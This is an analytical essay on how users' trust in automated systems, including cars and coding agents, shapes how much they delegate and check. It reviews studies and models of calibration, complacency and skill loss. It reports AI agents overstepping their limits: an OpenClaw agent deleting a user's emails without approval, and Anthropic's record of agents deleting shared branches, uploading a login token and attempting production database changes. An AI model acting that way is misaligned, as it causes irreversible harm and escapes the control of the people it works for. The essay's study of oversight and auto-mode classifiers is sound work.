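# Feedback between user trust and the autonomy of AI agents in deployed products

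## Trust, delegation and checking: the terms and two example products

Some products do work for a person who remains responsible for the result. A car steers itself down a motorway while the driver watches. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands, works through a bug report whether or not a programmer is watching. Trust in such a product can reinforce itself. People who trust it give it more work and check that work less. Because they find many of its errors by checking, they then notice fewer, even if the product makes as many as before. Noticing few errors leads them to trust it more, and the cycle repeats.

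UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the United Nations rules for approving driving-assistance systems, describes half of this loop. Its introduction warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time. Their trust is at least partly justified in this case, because the system is good. In the other half of the loop, less supervision leads to more trust, even if the system hasn't improved at all.

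### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on. Earlier authors had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and for the state of being vulnerable. To separate these meanings, Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

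People often don't rely on automation they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. So trust, in Lee and See's phrase, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. This makes the feedback between trust and autonomy hard to identify in real products, because product logs record behaviour, and a fall in checking does not by itself show a rise in trust. A programmer who approves forty commands in a row without reading them may trust the agent, or may be tired or facing a deadline.

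Reliance also combines delegation and checking, which can vary independently. Delegation means handing over a task, or the authority to act. Checking means any effort to find errors, such as watching the road, reading a command before approving it or testing a result. A programmer can have an agent build a whole feature and then test every line, or ask for a single function and paste it in unread. Lee and See mostly treat reliance as all-or-nothing, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would hide too much in an account of the feedback loop, because checking determines how many errors a user sees.

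Lee and See separate three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The feedback loop requires only trust based on performance, which is a belief or attitude about how reliably the system will do the job.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Suppose a coding agent gets 95 of every 100 bug fixes right. A user who expects about 95 has calibrated trust, which means their trust matches the agent's true reliability on that task. A user who expects 99 has what Lee and See call overtrust, and one who expects 80 has distrust. Trust overshoot is overtrust that develops when a user's trust rises above the agent's true reliability. The feedback loop would produce this overshoot if it works as described.

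A single number can mislead, though, and Lee and See describe two other ways trust can go wrong. If an update drops the agent to 85 correct fixes and the user's expectation barely changes, the trust has poor resolution. If the agent is right 95 times in 100 on bug fixes but only 70 times in 100 on database changes, and the user trusts it equally on both, the trust lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system's ability over time. A driver's trust has high temporal specificity if it falls when heavy rain reduces the system's ability. A user's trust can therefore be about right on average but badly wrong on the one task where an error has serious consequences.

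Too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse, terms Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where the assumptions behind it don't hold. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators refused automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

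Complacency, which has its own research literature, means checking a system less than its true error rate and the stakes warrant. Someone who rarely checks a very accurate system on tasks where mistakes do little harm may be using their time well, so how often a person checks is not enough to show whether they are complacent.

### What "more autonomy" can mean

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with a piece of work. It lists ways that acts of delegation can differ, including how long the task runs, how bad a failure would be, how hard the result is to verify, whether the effects are reversible, how much freedom the system has in pursuing sub-tasks, and whether monitoring is continuous, periodic or triggered by events.

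Depth of autonomy, which combines several of these terms, is how much a system may do, for how long and with what consequences, before a person must approve or step in. It depends at least on which actions the system may take, how long it may run, whether its actions can be undone, and who must approve them. These can vary independently. An agent that works overnight in a sealed container on a copy of the code has a long run and wide permissions but can do little damage. An agent that has the password to a company's live database can do a lot of damage even if it runs for only ten seconds. A claim that users are "giving agents more autonomy" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which of these increased.

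A rule the user wrote earlier, or a second AI model, can also approve actions in place of the user. Each such substitution removes a point at which the user would have looked at what the system was about to do.

### Partial driving automation

Partial driving automation controls a car's steering and speed together, but the driver must keep watching throughout. It is Level 2 on the six-level scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. Drivers may turn to something else only at Level 3 and above, where the system performs the whole driving task while engaged.

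A level describes the feature in use at that moment, so the same car can move between levels during one trip. It also describes the role that the feature's designers expect of the driver, which is not always what the driver does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level therefore stays the same when a driver checks the road less, and someone using a Level 2 feature is driving at Level 2 whether they watch the road constantly or read messages.

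According to the SAE chart in SAE Update (2022), the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The driver hands over some control but, as UNECE states, remains fully responsible. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, classes the technology as a convenience feature for long drives.

Because the design depends on the driver's attention, the car monitors it. Under the UN regulation, if the driver looks away from the road while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the system must prompt them to look back no more than 5 seconds later. If they don't, it must give a stronger warning with sound or vibration within 3 more seconds, and an alert to take control within another 5. The system must begin bringing the car to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the first stronger warning. Manufacturers may make the system act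 sooner. Together, the limits allow about 18 seconds between the driver looking away and the start of the stop, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres. A separate sequence applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

If the car has to start this stop more than once because the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the manufacturer must lock the feature for the rest of the trip. This is an autonomy limit, meaning a product rule that reduces what the system may do, or requires more checking, in response to the user's behaviour or to the risk. The limit has a gap because this kind of monitoring can detect where the driver is looking but, as UNECE acknowledges, cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally attending to the road.

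Some cars also propose manoeuvres such as lane changes and wait for the driver to confirm. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted draft amendments that would let the system start some manoeuvres, including overtaking, without that confirmation, and would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver would remain fully responsible. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that people are poor at supervising a machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. According to the record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative at the meeting also had reservations and thought the draft might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The amendments would increase autonomy in two dimensions, actions and approval, without changing the driver's duty to supervise.

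### Coding agents and their permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful second example because its documentation specifies who approves what. In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask the user's permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This request is called an approval prompt. A typical prompt shows the command that would run the project's tests and, according to Anthropic's documentation, offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

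Two of those four answers reduce the number of future prompts. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command gives permanent permission within that project, and can cover other commands that begin the same way. For file edits, the permission expires when the session ends. Users can also write rules to allow an action, force a prompt for it or forbid it, and rules that forbid an action override rules that allow it. A single keystroke can therefore answer one check and remove later ones, so delegation and checking are more closely linked than in a car.

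Permission modes change the baseline for a whole session. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, except for the last column, which is inferred from what each mode allows.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What remains for the user to check |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Edits and most commands, beforehand |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits, common file commands | Other commands beforehand, edits afterwards |
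| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves | The written plan, before any edits |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to a second model's review | The result, and any action the second model blocked |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | The list of permissions, and the result |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The result |

In auto mode the second model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to a live production system, and lets the agent edit project files or install software the project already lists. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, the prompts come back until the user approves an action. This limits autonomy as the car's lockout does, but it responds to the agent's behaviour, while the lockout responds to the driver's.

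Earlier versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the built-in default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, while telling users not to treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. After a change like this, people answer fewer prompts whether or not their trust has changed, so usage data has to be read with the default in mind.

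### Why the two products are different kinds of evidence

A driver has only seconds to react if the car drifts towards a barrier. Checking later is useless, and a missed error may kill someone. It is therefore hard to argue that a driver who stops watching at Level 2 has merely found a more efficient way to supervise.

A programmer can make that argument, and it is often a good one. Version control software stores earlier versions of every file in a project, so the programmer can skip the prompts, read the changes at the end and reverse the bad ones. Fewer approvals may just mean that the programmer checks later. But not every action can be reversed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use in which an agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster,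 and attempted changes to a production database.

The two products also produce different evidence about their users. Driving records are better for detecting a fall in checking, because a camera in the car can record where a driver looks. This measures checking fairly directly, though it doesn't show what the driver is thinking. A coding agent's logs record what the user approved and how long the agent ran, but not whether the user read a command before approving it. They can also miss the hour the user later spends testing the code in another window. Coding records are better for studying how users themselves increase autonomy, because a programmer can widen an agent's authority in the middle of a task. A driver can choose when to switch the feature on, but the manufacturer decides what it may do.

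## How trust becomes delegation

A programmer deciding whether to widen an agent's authority in the middle of a task faces much the same choice as a plant operator deciding whether to switch a pump from manual to automatic. In the classic account of that choice, Neville Moray and John Lee proposed that people hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, and take it back when the balance reverses. Someone can therefore delegate to a machine they barely trust if they have even less confidence in themselves.

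### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray studied this in 1992 using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

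Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (also the title of Lee and Moray's 1994 paper), reports four experiments with the simulated plant. In one, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and Moray's model reflects this by making trust after each trial depend partly on trust after the previous one. Another experiment added self-confidence. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. That is a close fit, but part of it comes from the operators' biases, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less.

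People also tend to keep working the way they already do. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disrupted operators' ability to run a plant by hand. Very few switched to automatic control, and some kept to manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. When faults disabled the automatic controllers instead, operators did switch to manual. The comparison is uneven because the second group had no working automation to stay with. Still, the result suggests that someone used to doing a job by hand may need a strong push before they delegate it.

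Two later process-control experiments in *The dynamics of trust* found the same relationship between trust and delegation when the partner was a person, though it was weaker.

### How trust moves with experience

Yang and colleagues measured how single successes and failures of an automated aid changed people's trust in it. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, asked which of two pictures they had seen before. After the participant's first guess, the aid recommended an answer and the participant made a final choice. Participants then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

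A correct recommendation from the aid raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one error undid roughly two to four successes. Trust fell by 3.7 points when participants had first chosen correctly and kept their answer despite bad advice, and by 5.0 when they followed the bad advice and got the answer wrong. People partly forgive an error that does no harm, even though it is equally good evidence about the aid's reliability.

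By the last trial, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, in the same order as the aids' true reliability. This shows that people can tell better automation from worse when they get prompt feedback. It doesn't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy.

### The Beta model, with numbers

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built these regularities into a simple model. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α is accumulated good experience and β is accumulated bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

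trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds another, w_f, to β. For most of the people Guo and Yang studied, w_f was larger than w_s. Suppose w_s is 20 and w_f is 50, values they use for illustration, and a new user starts with α and β both at 100.

| Experience so far | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| One success | 120 | 100 | 0.545 |
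| One failure | 100 | 150 | 0.400 |
| 90 successes and 10 failures | 1,900 | 600 | 0.760 |
| The same, then one more failure | 1,900 | 650 | 0.745 |

The first failure costs this user 10 percentage points of trust, but a failure after a hundred tasks costs only 1.5. Trust settles because each new result is small next to the history behind it. If e is the system's true error rate, trust approaches

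(1 − e)w_s / [(1 − e)w_s + e·w_f]

With an error rate of 10%, that gives 18/23, or about 0.78.

A trust level of 0.78, read as an expected success rate, is too low for a system that is right 90% of the time. So a user who sees every outcome and weighs failures this heavily ends up trusting the system too little. Trust overshoot would need another cause, such as errors the user never notices. Guo and Yang assume that the user learns the result immediately after each task. This often isn't true of code, because a bug may surface weeks later. In Gao and Lee's closed-loop model, by contrast, a person's reliance on the system can affect what they learn about it.

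Once trust has settled, it is also slow to fall when a system gets worse. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability, but the same arithmetic can be applied when reliability drops. If an update cuts the success rate to 70% after those first hundred tasks, ten more tasks with three failures lower trust only from 0.76 to 0.73.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats. To predict each person's trust, they used data from the other 38, the person's own first ten trust ratings and one rating in every ten after that. The typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. The model fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust kept swinging, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones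 did.

### Whether beliefs move at all

The Beta model moves trust a little after every result. Real people's stated beliefs often don't move at all.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 American adults working with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then rated, from 0 to 100, the AI's chance of being right next time and their confidence in their own ability.

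The results support the classic account. In an analysis that included both ratings, rating belief in the AI 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating in the next round, and rating self-confidence 10 points higher was associated with about 14% lower odds. The experiment measured delegation only as a choice to accept one answer, and participants did not assign long-running work or grant permissions.

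Biswas and colleagues also compared people's learning with a Bayesian benchmark, the change in belief that probability theory prescribes. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after seeing the AI get one answer right or one wrong. The researchers used these replies to estimate how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far each result should have moved it. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (a slope of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match).

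In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their data from the same 240 people and found that 67.3% of the belief reports behind that average did not change after feedback. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the benchmark. This does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, because selecting only the reports that changed raises the slope. An unchanged report also does not prove an unchanged belief, since the person may have rounded to a familiar number or tired of moving a slider.

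Even so, some participants' trust does seem to have stayed fixed. Those whose reports never changed in 30 rounds saw results just as surprising as everyone else's. Their reports ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with about 21 points for the others. Reports were more likely to change after a surprising result. At the same level of surprise, they were also more likely to change after an AI error than after a success. A user who already expects an agent to succeed may therefore hardly change their stated trust during a long run of successes, until a visible failure shifts it.

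People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even when it would still outperform the alternative. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, seems to conflict with the finding that people update too little, but they can both be true if most results don't change people's trust and a few striking errors change it a lot. Algorithm aversion slows the feedback between trust and autonomy, but only in response to errors that users see.

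### Trust carried from one task to another

Participants in the Biswas experiment carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis that adjusted less for stable differences between people. A person who rated the AI at 90 after the picture questions would therefore begin the grammar task 12 to 17 points higher than a person who rated it at 50, although the AI got only 30% of the grammar items right.

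Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust as the rational standard, which seems too strict. If I know little about an assistant, its success at one job is some evidence about how it will do at another. The danger is that users carry over too much trust when the new task differs in a way that matters, and they may not know which differences matter.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described a case of this in February 2026. Yue had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, change files and run commands. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had handled a test inbox for weeks before Yue gave it access to a real one. It then began deleting emails from the real inbox without asking. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the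 computer.

The agent was instructed to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for approval before acting. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of the session to save space. The agent lost the instruction in the process. In replies quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue admitted she had become "overconfident" after the weeks of success and said the agent had gained her trust.

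The test inbox gave good evidence of how the agent sorted email, but almost none of whether it would keep its instructions through a much bigger job, because the small inbox never triggered the step that failed. In Lee and See's terms, Yue's trust lacked functional specificity. She still wanted to approve the agent's actions, and she trusted it to keep asking. This is one person's account of one incident, so it can't show how often trust spreads like this, but it does show that weeks of real success can lead a user to the wrong conclusion.

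In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found that users' trust in an agent varied with the task. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate it after each on scales from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Students' ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

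High stakes alone don't explain the gap, since students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers considered the most consequential task. The agent only gave advice on the assignment, but it sent the email to another person and nobody could take it back. Students also thought the agent had done the email less well, which could account for some of the lower trust, and they gave their ratings after it had sent the message without showing them a preview. The study therefore shows that people distinguish between tasks once something has unsettled them, but it provides less evidence about whether they would do so beforehand, when they decide what to delegate.

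These findings may be compatible. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general impression of an agent's competence while wanting different amounts of control over different actions. If so, a user could overestimate an agent's ability on a new task and still insist on approving its emails.

### Delegation without trust

People also delegate for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent on a data science assignment. The participants had 30 minutes for the assignment, which the company had used in hiring and given candidates several days to complete.

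The participants' trust in AI was a poor predictor of how much they delegated. Four of the five novices who distrusted AI left the implementation to the agent, while five of the seven experts who trusted it steered the work themselves. The classic account can explain this, because the novices had even less confidence in their own data science than in the agent's. One designer, who reported the lowest trust in the study, said they needed to ask the AI to do things they didn't understand, even though it made them uncomfortable.

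People's accounts of their own delegation were also unreliable. Before the session, participants rated themselves on a five-level scale from leaving everything to the agent to staying fully involved. The researchers then rated them on the same scale using recordings of the session. Novices were about one level less involved than they had said, while experts were close to their own estimates on average. Only four of the 20 participants changed their self-rating afterwards. Part of the gap may exist because the question asked about participants' usual work, while the assignment was unfamiliar to many of them. But a company that surveys its users about how closely they supervise an agent should expect some of them to overstate it.

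Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. The study included only 20 people, all from one company, so these findings need further testing.

Everyone in the study faced the same deadline, so the results can't show how much the deadline increased delegation. It could have done so because participants who stayed more involved produced less complete work, which gave anyone who wanted to finish a reason to hand more over, whatever they thought of the agent. A heavy workload creates the same incentive. Defaults can increase delegation without the user making any decision, as when Anthropic made auto mode the standard setting in Claude Code.

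## Why people check less after they delegate

People tend to check a task less once they have delegated it. Sometimes checking is no longer worth the time. Sometimes their attention shifts to other work, whether or not they meant it to. After delegating for a long time, they may also lack the skill to check the task usefully.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs some time or effort, c. It brings a benefit only if the output contains an error, which has probability e (the true error rate), and only if the check catches that error, which has probability d. Catching it avoids a loss, L. On average a check therefore saves e·d·L, and it pays when

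e·d·L > c

Suppose a coding agent gets 5% of its bug fixes wrong. Reading a fix takes 6 minutes and catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error causes 300 minutes of work later. Reading a fix then prevents an average of 9 minutes of later work, more than the 6 minutes it takes. If an update cuts the error rate to 2%, reading prevents only 3.6 minutes of work, so a programmer who still reads every fix loses an average of 2.4 minutes each time. Reading saves time overall only if the error rate is above about 3.3%, which is 6/(0.6 × 300).

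| Situation | e | d | L (minutes) | Average saving from a 6-minute check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, original agent | 5% | 0.6 | 300 | 9.0 minutes | Yes |
| Bug fixes, improved agent | 2% | 0.6 | 300 | 3.6 minutes | No |
| Database changes, improved agent | 2% | 0.6 | 4,800 | 57.6 minutes | Yes |
| Bug fixes, original agent, less skilled reader | 5% | 0.3 | 300 | 4.5 minutes | No |

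Checking less is correct once the agent is reliable enough, at least on tasks where errors do little harm. The database row shows why the same programmer should keep checking where an error could mean losing two weeks of work.

Users don't know the error rate e, so they act on what they believe it to be. Take a user who thinks the original agent gets 1% of fixes wrong when it really gets 5% wrong. This user estimates that a check saves 1.8 minutes, less than the check takes, so they skip it and lose 3 minutes per fix on average. They look just like a user who stopped reading because the agent had improved, and only the true error rate distinguishes the two.

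Checking is worth somewhat more than the rule's e·d·L, because it also helps the user judge how reliable the agent is and keeps them in practice.

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. Participants reported checking less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the AI had been doing well. One said they would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. Another said they examined the system's work at first, but "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

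People who deliberately check less may still be checking too little. One participant said of skipping evaluation, "I know it is not good", and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

### Attention divided between tasks

Attention can also drift without any such calculation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

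After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. Detection seems to have suffered because the automation behaved the same way throughout, so people had little reason to revise how they watched it. The result doesn't show that better automation makes people less watchful, because the constant-reliability condition included automation that was consistently poor.

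When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. They monitored badly when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management. Other activities can distract users of coding agents in the same way, because the agents work for minutes at a time without input. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked in the background. Distracted drivers have a related problem, but much less time to recover.

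Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and attributed complacency largely to manual tasks drawing attention away from the automated one. Their review also covered automation bias, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss problems it doesn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the review found that experts were affected too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. That is discouraging for products that rely on a notice telling users to double-check the output.

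Automation bias can be severe even when people are looking at the evidence. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. In the rule above, the wrong suggestion lowered d, the chance that the readers' check would catch the error.

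### Complacent compared with what?

Neville Moray, who worked with John Lee on trust and delegation, thought researchers used the word "complacency" too freely. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They objected that a missed failure doesn't show that the operator looked too rarely. To show that, a researcher needs to know how often an ideal operator would have looked.

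In the bug-fix example, a programmer using the improved agent is right to stop reading its fixes, even though they will then miss every error it makes, about two in every hundred fixes. A programmer using the original agent is right to read every fix but will still miss 40% of the errors. An investigator who started from one of these missed errors could wrongly call either programmer careless.

In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues reported how many failures people caught, but a low detection rate alone can't establish complacency. This weakens their result but doesn't refute it. People with variable-reliability automation caught more failures while doing the same tasks, so better monitoring was clearly possible. They may have done worse on the tracking and fuel tasks as a result, in which case catching more failures wasn't necessarily better overall.

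Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and scored each pattern of looking by how far it was from that optimum. In their model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less optimally.

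That is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure, because it compares behaviour with a benchmark, but it still depends on the costs that Bagheri and Jamieson assigned. Their finding that reliability shouldn't change how people monitor doesn't apply to the programmer in the example, because a better agent makes checking less worthwhile for that programmer. Calling users of coding agents complacent would require working out e, d, L and c for the tasks those users do.

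### Lapses that people do not notice

Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had not realised at the time that they were checking less. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another noticed only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The same person could skip checks deliberately in one situation and without noticing in another, so sorting users into careful and careless types would be a mistake.

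Interviews like these depend on memory, and people can't report lapses they never discovered. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

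Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. A person's confidence in an agent's work therefore gives little indication of how well they checked it.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the missed defects.

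Many of the misses happened even though participants checked. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. These misses reflect a low d, so a product that only asks for more checking may do little to prevent them.

Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how well their first three solutions had performed. This feedback may have made them more careful, although the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. People therefore don't always get worse at checking as they work, though detection can fall over a session in other settings.

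Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall detection was almost the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). I think this possible fading effect is still worth investigating, because a user whose alertness disappears after one success would quickly return to light checking.

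The study did not measure how closely participants would have checked before they came to trust agents, so the misses can't show how much of the problem came from delegation. The participants also worked on small laboratory tasks, where an uncaught bug would hurt nobody.

### Losing the skill to check

How well someone checks depends partly on how well they know the work. In the same study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more defects. If long delegation erodes programming skill, it should make people worse at catching an agent's errors.

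Lower skill also makes each check less worthwhile. In the last row of the table above, halving d makes a 6-minute check no longer worth the time, even though the agent still gets 5% of its fixes wrong. A programmer who then stops reading the code is making a reasonable choice given their ability, and may do better to run more tests or ask a colleague. But if nobody adopts another check, the errors go uncaught.

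Gan and Gan trace the worry about lost skill to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. The nearest medical evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Before doctors began using AI to help find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), they found at least one in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found one in only 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the fall. According to Bauer, other researchers have disputed that AI use caused it, and the paper now carries a correction.

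A simulator study that Gan and Gan review suggests that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Checking an agent's code presumably depends more on thinking skills than on manual control. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand.

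How much of the work must a person keep doing to hold their skill steady? Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, give an answer in a model of a worker who is less skilled than the AI. It uses four quantities:

- h is the share of the work that goes through the person instead of the AI alone.
- π is the AI's failure rate, the probability that it can't do the task on its own and the person must do it.
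- φ is the rate at which the person learns from practice.
- γ is the rate at which their skill fades when the AI does the work.

The person gains skill when they are engaged and the AI fails, in proportion to φ·h·π. They lose skill on the share of work they leave to the AI, in proportion to γ(1 − h). The full model multiplies both terms by the same two factors, the chance that the AI works and the gap between its ability and the person's, so these cancel. Skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss:

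φhπ = γ(1 − h), which gives h = γ/(φπ + γ)

For software development, Bauer sets φ at 0.60, γ at 0.55 and the AI's failure rate, π, at 0.30. The minimum share is then 0.55/(0.18 + 0.55), or about 75%. If the failure rate falls to 10%, the share rises to 90%, and at 3% it is 97%. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. A more reliable AI gives the person less practice, while their skill keeps fading whenever the AI does the work.

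These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Bauer says the parameters are not estimates and are right only in sign and order of magnitude. The 30% failure rate is based on studies from 2022 and 2023 of security flaws in GitHub Copilot's code, which are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The high value for γ is based on falling employment among young software developers, which is evidence about hiring, not about how fast people forget.

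When Bauer halves γ or raises it by half, the share for software stays between 60% and 82%. But the formula is just as sensitive to φ. If people learned five times as fast from failures, with φ at 3, the share would be only 38%.

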